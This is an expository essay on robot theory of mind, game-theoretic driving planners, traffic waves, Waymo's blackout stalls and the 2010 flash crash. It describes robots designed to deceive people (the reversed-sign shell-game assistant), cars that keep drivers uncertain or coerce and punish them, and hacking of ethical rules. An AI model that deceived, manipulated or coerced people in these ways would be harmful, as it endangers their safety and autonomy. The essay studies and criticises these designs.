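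Blum and colleagues point out that if the robot simulated far enough into the future, almost every action would eventually lead to danger, and the robot would be paralysed. They therefore limited the look-ahead to between 7.5 and 15 seconds, shortened it when an action led to danger, and ignored robots outside a small area. With these shortcuts, the engine ran only about nine simulations per update.

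### Two robots in each other's way

In the corridor experiment, only one robot predicted what the others would do. Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment* describes how Mathias Schmerling of the Humboldt University of Berlin adapted the corridor code to test what happens when two robots with consequence engines meet head-on.

In four of five runs, the robots passed each other without trouble, usually because one turned aside first. In the fifth, both turned at the same moment, one to its left and the other to its right, which put them on the same side. They did a short "dance", like two people trying to pass on a pavement, before getting past. Each had wrongly predicted that the other would keep going straight.

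In level-k terms, each robot was a level-1 player that assumed the other was level 0. Moving both up a level would not reliably help, because two level-2 robots would each expect the other to turn aside, and both would drive straight on. Deeper reasoning works when only one robot does it, but the robots would need a way to decide which one. A rule that everyone passes on the right would prevent the dance without any prediction.

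### Whether the robots have a theory of mind

Winfield lists the dance as a demonstration of false beliefs. Each robot had a false expectation, but neither attributed a false belief to the other. A child must attribute a false belief to Maxi to say where he will look for his chocolate. Winfield claims only that the experiments demonstrate some components of theory of mind. He says his group recognised the connection only afterwards, and that none of the robots would pass Premack and Woodruff's tests.

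The robots come closest to inverse planning in an experiment on imitation. One robot watched another travel to a destination and simulated the routes that various goals would require. When the demonstrator took a detour although the direct path was open, the observer inferred that the detour was part of the goal and copied it. When an obstacle had forced the detour, the observer went straight to the destination. A robot that copied only movements would have repeated the detour in both cases. But the observer used its inference to imitate, not to protect anyone.

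Winfield conceded in 2018 that a robot may not need theory of mind to behave ethically, which appears to conflict with his other statements. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics of machine ethics, he is "convinced" that to behave ethically an agent must model itself and others and predict the consequences of all their actions. In an earlier book chapter, *Robots with internal models*, he suggests that safe and ethical robots may be impossible without mechanisms for self-awareness.

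The two claims are hard to reconcile under the definition he adopted in 2018, which describes theory of mind as the ability to explain and predict one's own actions and those of other intelligent agents. They are consistent if theory of mind means attributing beliefs and goals. An ethical robot would then need a response model but not a theory of mind, as in the e-puck rescues.

Even that weaker requirement is too strong for some duties. A robot that stops whenever anyone comes near can avoid injuring people without modelling them. Rescue is harder to do without such a model, because whether someone needs help depends on where they are about to go. A fixed rule might still keep people out of a single hole, but only because its designer had already predicted what people would do there.

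Winfield noted in a footnote to his concession that having a theory of mind does not make an agent ethical. He and Dieter Vanderelst demonstrated this with a robot that was supposed to be helpful.

### The same predictions turned against the player

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used two Nao robots to play a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot stood in for a human player and the other was its assistant. Only the assistant knew which button was correct. About once a second, the assistant inferred from the player's direction which button the player was heading for. It then predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It assumed that the player would go wherever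 it pointed.

The assistant scored each predicted outcome with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance in metres from the incorrect button. Someone standing on that button scores about 0.08, while someone half a metre away scores 0.92. The assistant calculated one score for the player and one for itself, and a single line of code determined which of them it tried to maximise.

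| What the assistant maximises | Player heading for the correct button | Player heading for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the player switches |
| Its own score | Walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Walks to the correct button and lets the player lose |
| Minus the player's score | Points to the incorrect button, and the player switches | Does nothing |

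If the player is heading for the incorrect button, doing nothing leaves the player's score at 0.08. Pointing to the correct button raises it to nearly 1, so the helpful assistant points. If the score is negated, the same predictions give values of −0.08 and nearly −1, so the assistant does nothing.

The deception worked because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the player to follow every hint, so it was as gullible as Briggs's GI-1. A person would probably stop trusting the assistant after losing a few times. To keep cheating, the assistant would need to work out what the person believed about it, so theory of mind would make it more harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield argue more generally that the better a robot understands people's weaknesses and desires, the more useful it is to someone who wants to misuse it.

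Vanderelst and Winfield worry about three kinds of misuse. A dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician might choose harmful settings, and a hacker might alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, as would a robot that checked its rules against a secure server and switched them off if the check failed, but attackers can steal keys. They conclude that even with strong regulation, the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

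Other machine ethicists are less pessimistic. Ben Byford, one of Winfield's co-authors in the reply to critics, argues that driverless cars often have to act too quickly for a human to make the decision, and that giving up on moral machines there would be a poor choice. Adam Poulsen would let robots make ethical decisions where sensible, but only in predetermined situations. Winfield remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world, although he values them for research.

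Vanderelst and Winfield are right that a few explicit ethical rules make an easy target, since an attacker may only have to reverse a sign. But leaving the rules out would not remove the danger. Even without them, a driverless car must predict where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid hitting them, and an attacker who took control of its planner could use those predictions to aim at them. The car would still need protection against hackers, and it would have no reason to leave its route to help anyone.

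## Cars that plan around other drivers' reactions

A car that predicts where everyone else is going can still get stuck. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Suppose a driverless car needs a 30-metre gap to join a motorway where the cars are 20 metres apart. If it assumes they will all hold their course and speed, it will find no safe moment to merge. Human drivers join such traffic by edging in until someone makes room.

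A robot that assumes other people's movements are fixed can freeze in a crowd, and more precise forecasts would not help. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) argues that the robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates that people will cooperate. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) find the same fault in driving software that predicts other cars' paths and then plans around them as if they were fixed. This can make a car too cautious and sometimes unsafe.

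### Leader-follower planning

Leader-follower planning drops that assumption. For each action the car might take, it computes how the other driver would respond, and it then chooses the action with the best result for itself. The method's other name, Stackelberg planning, comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied it to driving. It consists of two optimisations, one nested inside the other:

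u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(s, u_R, u_H*(s, u_R))

u_H*(s, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(s, u_R, u_H)

Here s is the current situation, including both cars' positions and speeds. The car's steering and acceleration over the next few seconds are u_R, and the human driver's are u_H. R_R and R_H are the total rewards for the car and the driver over that time, and "arg max" means the choice that makes a reward largest. The lower line gives the driver's best response to any plan the car might adopt. The upper line gives the car's best plan, taking that response into account.

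The car needs an estimate of R_H, the driver's reward function. Researchers get it from recordings of people driving, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method works much like Baker's inverse planning, but it infers how much drivers care about things like speed and distance from other cars rather than where they are heading.

In an invented example of the calculation, a car can merge ahead of a driver or wait and merge behind her, and she can brake or keep her speed.

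| Car's action | Driver brakes | Driver keeps her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | Car 3, driver −1 | Car −100, driver −100 (crash) |
| Wait and merge behind | Car 0, driver 0 | Car 1, driver 2 |

If the car merges ahead, the driver gets −1 by braking and −100 by crashing, so she brakes. If the car waits, she gets 2 by keeping her speed and 0 by braking, so she keeps her speed. The car compares its payoff of 3 for merging with 1 for waiting, and merges ahead. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle would assume that she keeps her speed whatever it does, so it would compare −100 for merging with 1 for waiting, and wait. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with one car that merges behind a driver and another that merges ahead because it expects her to brake.

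Their simulated car also influenced people in less obvious ways. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. These movements came out of the optimisation; nobody had programmed them as signals. In a user study, people's responses suggested that the car could influence them as planned. A longer paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that the method was also more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles.

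### Drivers who learn the car's habits

The formula predicts the same response to the same manoeuvre however often the driver has seen it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having each participant encounter a leader-follower car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose what to do from a menu. Another ten used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. Participants earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions. The car's reward function subtracted the human driver's speed and penalised collisions, so the car did best by making people yield.

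People yielded at first, but they learned to ignore the car or drive around it. By the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, and the drivers in the simulator travelled significantly farther along the road.

The online roundabout was an exception, with no significant change. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car's influence on them could not fall much. In the simulator, drivers' progress increased at the roundabout too.

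Sagheb and colleagues had the simulator participants practise without the autonomous car until they drove at an expert level, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change. But the study had no comparison group driving beside a car that didn't try to influence them, so some participants may have grown bolder just because they only lost points for crashing in the simulation. The result is still a problem for any planner that relies on a driver's first reaction, since commuters might meet the same model of car every day.

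### Making the car harder to predict

Sagheb and colleagues propose to preserve the car's influence by making it less predictable, and they tried three methods. One adds random noise to the car's actions, within limits meant to prevent collisions. Another rewards the car for following a path unlike its earlier ones. The third, which they call belief entropy, rewards the car for keeping people unsure of its aims.

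Belief entropy is the person's uncertainty about what the car is trying to do, and the car's reward includes the expected value of this uncertainty. To calculate it, the car estimates what she thinks its aims are, for example whether it is trying to avoid a collision. It assumes that after each encounter, she gives more weight to the aims that best explain its behaviour. If she is 90% sure that the car will try to avoid her, her uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when she thinks the chances are even. The car can therefore increase its reward by making her less sure that it will avoid her.

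Belief entropy slowed all five kinds of simulated driver more than the ordinary leader-follower planner or added noise did. Some of these drivers were trained on the earlier participants' behaviour. Sagheb and colleagues then tested it with eleven people who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone tried to cross in front of them. If someone insisted on going first, the drone had to back up. The ordinary drone always gave way at the same distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Each participant met each drone 25 times, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up than the ordinary one.

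This shows that the unpredictable drone got its way more often. The evidence that it kept its influence longer is weaker, because the ordinary drone's loss of influence between the first eight and last eight encounters was not statistically significant.

The ethical objection is that the method works by withholding information people need to stay safe. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may "mislead" people, and contrast this with the usual practice of designing robots to reveal their intentions. A pedestrian who can't tell whether a car will stop has to give it more room. A driver who can't tell may brake harder than necessary and endanger whoever is behind. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, warn that a car that seems to hesitate between yielding and passing could confuse others and cause accidents or traffic jams.

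In the designers' defence, human drivers also vary from one encounter to the next, and the drone still backed up for anyone who insisted. But there is evidence that a car can do better by being predictable. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study repeated games in which the follower has to learn the leader's strategy by watching it. If a car stops for pedestrians 70% of the time, someone who has met it 10 times will typically misjudge that figure by about 14 percentage points, and after 40 encounters by about 7. If the car always stops, the pedestrian learns its strategy in one encounter. The leader does worse whenever the follower responds to a mistaken estimate, so it may benefit from a less random strategy, even one that would be worse if the follower already knew it. Less random strategies also did better with people in a driving simulator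 experiment that Karabag and colleagues ran.

The two findings differ because they come from different games. Karabag and colleagues study encounters between parties who are not adversaries, so the car benefits when people understand it. In Sagheb's driving study, the car gained only when the human driver lost speed, so a driver who understood that had good reason to get around it. If a car must hide its aims to keep its influence, its designer should probably reconsider those aims.

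### Courteous and coercive influence

The merging example has a similar conflict. Merging ahead gives the car 3 and the driver −1, a total of 2, while waiting gives them 1 and 2, a total of 3. If the car merges ahead, it uses its correct prediction of the driver's response to gain 2 for itself, while she loses 3. Its choice depends on how much weight its reward function gives to her result. With a weight of w, merging ahead is worth 3 − w and waiting is worth 1 + 2w, so the car waits if w is greater than two-thirds.

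Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses this weight as an angle φ:

value = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

An egoist has an angle of 0° and ignores the other person. A prosocial agent has an angle of 45° and counts both equally, while an altruist has an angle of 90° and counts only the other. Competitive agents have negative angles, so they gain from the other's loss. In the merging example, the car waits if its angle is greater than about 34°. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues brought the measure into driverless-car planning in 2019 by giving every driver's reward function an angle. The car can then allow for the chance that a prosocial driver will make room when an egoistic one would not. Schwarting's thesis, *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments* (2021), describes agents that predict people's intentions and communicate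 their own through their movements.

By this measure, the car in Sagheb's driving study was more hostile than an ordinary competitor, because its reward function gave no weight to its own progress and a negative weight to the human driver's. Sagheb and colleagues describe the car's purpose as keeping others below the speed limit, but the function penalised any forward speed by the human driver, even below the limit. The car closely resembles the shell-game assistant that Vanderelst and Winfield made treacherous by reversing a sign.

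A designer can also add courtesy terms that penalise the car for particular ways of imposing on other drivers. Fisac and colleagues suggest a penalty for making others manoeuvre abruptly. They argue that a better model of the interaction need not make a car more aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective it is given. But they also show that a poor model can make it too aggressive. Ordinary leader-follower planning assumes that the human will accept the car's plan and adapt to it, whereas a real driver may accelerate to close the gap. Their own planner plans about five seconds ahead in half-second steps and lets the car and the human driver influence each other at every step. In one simulation, the car moved up behind a slower driver to press her to change lanes, and overtook in the other lane if she did not.

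Benefits to traffic as a whole can also justify influencing a driver, though she may gain nothing herself. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses the same nested formula to rearrange traffic. Driverless cars can follow one another closely, so a road holds more vehicles if they travel together. Suppose half of all cars are driverless, each car is 5 metres long, and the gap between cars is 10 metres when one driverless car follows another and 30 metres otherwise. In random order, each car takes up an average of 30 metres, including its gap. If the driverless cars form one long line, the average falls to 25 metres and the road holds 20% more cars. To form the line, a driverless car might slow down in front of someone until she changes lanes. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that such planning can implicitly "manipulate" drivers.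 They demonstrated it in simulation, which does not show how long real drivers would put up with it.

### Drivers who bully cautious cars

People can also take advantage of a car that always gives way. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this in an online game. A participant and a driverless car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the car backed off whenever the participant drove onto the bridge out of turn.

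In the ordinary leader-follower solution to this game, the car bullies the human by always crossing first, whoever has the right of way, because it can count on the human to avoid a crash. Cooper and colleagues instead had the car follow the right-of-way rules and punish anyone who had bullied it in the previous round. When punishing, the car still maximises its own reward against the driver's best response, but only among strategies that leave the driver with no more than a set amount, in this case 2 cents. The car therefore took the bridge, blocked the driver for 18 seconds and then drove on, honking throughout.

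About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 (55%) in the group that faced punishment, a statistically significant difference. In the control group, 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the other group. The horn may have contributed, since Cooper and colleagues did not test the punishment without it, although participants mostly cited the lost time.

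Here the car's influence depended on people learning its habits, because a threat deters only someone who expects the car to carry it out. Deciding to punish didn't require theory of mind either, since the car only had to remember whether the driver had forced it off the bridge in the last round. It did not check whether she had done so on purpose, so a driver who had misjudged the distance would have been punished too. Briggs thought such a check was essential for a robot dealing with a deceptive operator. On a real road, the car might never meet her again, and an 18-second blockade would also delay everyone behind her. A traffic light at the bridge would protect the cautious car without punishing anyone.

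### Beliefs, goals and reactions

Leader-follower planners model part of a driver's mind. They attribute preferences to her and assume that she acts on them, whereas simpler models assume only that a moving agent keeps its course and speed. But the basic version attributes no beliefs to her beyond those the car has. It assumes that she sees the car and knows what it is about to do, which Fisac and colleagues call hardly realistic except over very short periods.

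In the merging example, this assumption could be fatal. If the driver fails to brake with probability p, the car's expected reward for merging ahead is 3 − 103p, so waiting is better once p exceeds about 1.9%. Modelling the driver as slightly irrational does not capture this risk. The usual formula makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so a driver who loses 1 by braking and 100 by crashing would fail to brake with a probability of about e⁻⁹⁹, practically zero. But a driver looking at her phone fails to brake because she falsely believes that the road ahead is clear. A planner that models only her preferences will predict her behaviour as badly as a child who expects Maxi to look in the green cupboard.

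*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* deals with some of this uncertainty by having the car edge forward and use the driver's reaction to estimate her driving style or how attentive she is. This worked significantly better than passive observation. If she doesn't react, the car can learn that it should stay where it is without working out what she believes. A response model that included attention could therefore prevent the crash without representing a false belief. However, edging forward may startle a driver who was paying attention.

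Sagheb's belief-entropy planner goes further towards theory of mind because it tracks what the person believes about the robot's aims, which is a second-order attribution. The planner uses this estimate to keep the person uncertain. The designer could use the same estimate for a more considerate objective by reversing the sign of the uncertainty term, which would reward the car for making its intentions clear.

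More recent planners also differ in what they assume about other drivers. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys methods for highways, motorway entrances, roundabouts, intersections without signals, and racing. In a Bayesian game, the car assigns probabilities to different types of driver, such as those who will yield and those who won't, and updates those probabilities as it observes their behavior. Other planners use level-k reasoning to allow for people who think only a step or two ahead. Lin and Tian say that combining realism with robust performance across varied traffic is still difficult in simulations. The experiments with people described above took place in games, simulators and a laboratory, so they don't show how such planners would affect traffic on public roads.

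A car sometimes doesn't need to predict what another driver will do. In Lin and Tian's example of a merge, car A can yield or accelerate while car B merges early or late. A scores 2 or 5 by yielding and 1 or 3 by accelerating, and yielding scores higher whatever B does. Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic, but a car could still check for one before trying to work out what other drivers are thinking.

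### Beyond the nearest driver

Most of these planners account for only one other driver's reactions. Fisac and colleagues limit theirs to pairs of vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle could be in 100 states, there would be 10,000 combinations for two vehicles and 10 billion for five. In the scheme by Lazar and colleagues, each driverless car considers its influence on a single human driver and treats the actions of all other vehicles, including driverless ones, as fixed.

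A planner that models only its own car and the nearest driver can miss harm that spreads to other drivers. Suppose merging ahead gives the car a reward of 3 and the nearest driver −1, while waiting gives the car 1 and the driver 2. If the car gives other people's rewards half the weight of its own, it values merging at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and waiting at 1 + 1 = 2, so it merges. Now add a second driver close behind the first, who must brake if the first does and has the same rewards. Merging is then worth 3 − 1 = 2 and waiting is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so the car should wait, even though its concern for others and its prediction of the nearest driver's response haven't changed. If the braking continues down the line, it may grow into a traffic wave, which such a planner would not foresee.

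Deciding which drivers to include is difficult. Wang and colleagues describe a common test, which counts two road users as interacting if their paths will soon conflict. A driver several cars back may fail this test even though she will soon have to brake. Mean-field games, which Lin and Tian mention among recent approaches, handle many vehicles by having each car respond to the overall distribution of traffic instead of to every driver individually. This keeps the computation manageable but may obscure the one driver who is following too closely.

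An autonomous car could protect the whole line of traffic without modelling any of the drivers in it by merging only into gaps large enough that the driver behind does not have to brake. If she keeps her speed, the drivers behind her have nothing to react to. In light traffic, this simple rule would prevent most of the cascading harm that an elaborate planner could prevent. But the car might never find such a gap in dense traffic, and it would freeze again. If a designer relaxed the rule to allow gentle braking, they would need to know how strongly the drivers further back would react.

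## Traffic waves, stalled robotaxis and the 2010 flash crash

On a busy road, one driver braking lightly can bring cars far behind to a standstill. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that this can happen without an accident, a junction or a closed lane. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* describes their experiment, in which 22 cars drove around a single-lane circuit 230 metres long. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, with the drivers keeping to a steady 30 km/h. Then a wave formed and travelled backwards around the circuit. Some cars almost stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front.

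Each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length. If the cars were 4.5 metres long, the gaps were about 6 metres, which a car at 30 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds.

The circuit had no bottleneck, which counts against the view of some traffic engineers that every jam has one and seems to come from nowhere only when nobody has looked far enough for the cause. *An accident?* (2008), a press account of the research, attributes jams without a bottleneck to tiny fluctuations that set off a chain reaction when there are too many cars on the road.

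### How braking grows from car to car

A driver who reacts slightly late has to brake slightly harder than the car in front. Suppose each driver multiplies the drop in speed by 1.05. After 20 cars, it has grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, so a drop of 2 km/h becomes one of about 5 km/h. After 56 cars, or about two and a half laps of the circuit, the drop reaches 30 km/h and a car has to stop. If each driver multiplies the drop by 0.95 instead, it shrinks to about 0.36 of its original size after 20 cars and soon disappears. Whether a jam forms therefore depends on a difference in driving too small for anyone to notice.

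In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues put one automatically controlled car on a circular track among human drivers. A review, *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), describes a run in which a wave of braking and accelerating appeared and had become regular after about 90 seconds. The researchers then switched on the automatic control, so the person in the car only had to steer, and the wave soon dissolved. With one controlled car out of 22, the group used less fuel and braked hard less often.

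One controlled car can offset 21 drivers because their effects on a disturbance multiply. If each driver multiplies the disturbance by 1.05, the 21 of them multiply it by about 2.8 per lap. The wave then shrinks with every lap if the controlled car passes on less than 36% of what reaches it. The controller can work from the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. It aims for a steady speed near the average of the traffic and closes gaps slowly, so the drivers behind it have less to react to.

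On a motorway, a wave does not return to the same controlled car. If that car passes on 30% of a disturbance, it can compensate for at most 24 human drivers who each amplify it by 5%, so a long line of traffic needs several such cars. Researchers tested 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) reports the effect of one of them, which drove differently from the others in one of the four lanes. A monitoring system that tracked every vehicle on the road recorded smaller swings in speed over time and smaller speed differences between vehicles. This is encouraging, but traffic on an open road changes for many reasons, so one car's effect is harder to establish there than on a closed circuit.

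A jam formed on Sugiyama's circuit even though every driver was a person with theory of mind, able to reason about the others' beliefs. A driver might have correctly predicted that the person behind would brake 5% harder than she did, and still have seen no reason to drive differently, because an extra 5% does no harm at the next car. The danger came from the combined effect of all 22 drivers' reactions. The controlled car only had to respond less sharply than the people around it, and it didn't have to compute that combined effect either.

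### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo got stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote human assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars did well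 early in the blackout, but that their requests overloaded the system as the evening went on.

An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. If assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 16 arrive, cars seldom wait long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After 40 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait ten minutes. It is reasonable for each car to ask for help, since a short wait is better than a crash. But each request lengthens the wait for other cars, and the car that made it may block a lane while it waits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult in a system that treats every car as independent.

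KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled for two minutes or more. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives the company's Bay Area fleet as more than 800, so KQED's figure may count stops rather than cars. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

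Some of the confusion that evening was between people. A dispatcher for the city's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggest that nobody told the mayor at once. He was still asking after 8:24 p.m. whether the cars were off the roads. Waymo's staff, rather than its cars, could have helped here by keeping track of what the mayor did not know.

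The cars hardly needed theory of mind to predict the queue. They belonged to one company's fleet, so if one car was uncertain at a dark junction, others were likely to be uncertain too. The cars could also have checked the length of the queue and, if the wait was too long, kept treating the junction as a four-way stop or parked out of the way.

The argument for theory of mind is stronger at the junction itself. Drivers at a traffic light that has lost power have to work out who means to go next, and a car that did this well might need less help. But Waymo attributed the checks to a cautious procedure from its early deployment, which had worked in smaller outages and which it was now adapting to the size of its fleet. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than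 a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars more information about outages. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet in a regional blackout, so cars at dark traffic lights would not have to contact an assistant. Waymo also gave its emergency-line staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's representatives would not say how many extra staff the company had hired for emergencies, or promise to connect its software to the city's "avoid the area" alerts.

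### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A joint report by the SEC, which regulates US share trading, and the CFTC, which regulates US futures trading, traces the fall to the E-mini. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $50,000 at the time. That afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis to protect itself against further losses. The main share indices, by then down more than 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% within minutes.

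The company's selling algorithm set its sales at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to the report quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. Such a rule normally keeps a seller from flooding the market, because the algorithm sells slowly when trading is light. But volume does not show how many people want to hold what is for sale. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If the buyers then resell the same contracts to one another and the volume doubles, it sells 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

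The regulators found that something like this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began to sell too and passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which Euromoney's *Circular trading* calls a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. New York time, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of nearly 2,700 a minute. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. At its average pace, the algorithm alone would have used these up in under 25 seconds if no new buyers had arrived.

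The exchange's operator, CME Group, later testified that the price fell by 12.75 index points in about half a second when several participants together sold 1,100 contracts. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction and then rose by more than 40 points.

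The pause did not protect the markets for individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 values. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers' orders, including stop orders that the fall had triggered.

### The dispute over the cause

In response to the report, CME Group (2010) objected to the focus on the mutual fund company. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and the company sold more than half of them while the market was rising again. During the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the low point, it accounted for less than 5% of sales. These figures fit the regulators' account, in which the algorithm had sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. They show that others did most of the selling during the steepest part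 of the fall, but not that those sellers would have behaved the same way without the company's earlier sales. CME Group also had an interest in defending its market and its customers' trades.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. This makes it less likely that these traders panicked or changed their strategy, but their usual trading could still have added to the crash. They and the slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000.

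Other researchers disagree on how the mutual fund company sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund company's algorithm never placed orders that would trade immediately at the available price. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of its orders were of this type. They also suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Another team found that the pattern of orders showed signs of trouble hours before the crash.

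A selling algorithm with even a crude response model might have slowed down when the price fell faster than usual. The exchange hides traders' identities, so the algorithm would have had trouble modelling individual minds, but it had access to the buy orders at the ten price levels nearest the last trade. Theory of mind might also have made matters worse. A firm that correctly inferred that someone had 75,000 contracts to sell could have profited by selling first or by waiting to buy at a lower price, and either would have deepened the fall.

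### Simple rules and the models behind them

In all three cases, the damage depended on a quantity that belonged to the group, which a leader-follower planner concerned with one neighbour would have missed:

| Cascade | Reaction of one neighbour | Quantity that mattered | Simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic wave | Brakes slightly harder | Growth of the disturbance over all the cars | A car that keeps a steady speed and closes gaps slowly |
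| Stalled robotaxis | Waits for an assistant | Requests arriving, compared with requests answered | Instructions to the whole fleet |
| Flash crash | Buys and quickly resells | Buy orders left in the market | A five-second pause |

This is a strong argument for simple rules. A gap between cars gives a driver time to react whether the one in front brakes out of fear, habit or distraction. A circuit breaker, an automatic pause in trading, depends on the price, not on who is selling, why they are selling, or whether the agents care about the harm they do to others. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, a similar safeguard, triggers when a price moves too far within a set time.

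Even so, somebody had to predict how the agents would respond. A designer who sets the threshold for a trading pause must know that stop orders can trigger one another. A pause also helps only if buyers return, so the designer has to judge why they left. If they left because they couldn't tell whether the fall reflected bad news, a few seconds to check may bring them back, but a pause won't restore the price if the bad news is real. Traders who see a pause coming may hurry to sell before it starts. On a motorway, drivers from the next lane may cut into the gap that a wave-damping car leaves open, which cannot happen on a single-lane circuit.

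An agent can avoid taking part in a cascade without any theory of mind, but its designers need a model of how the whole group responds, and sometimes of what its members believe. The flash crash is weaker evidence for pausing trading than its timing suggests, because it was a single event and nobody knows whether buyers would have returned within seconds anyway.

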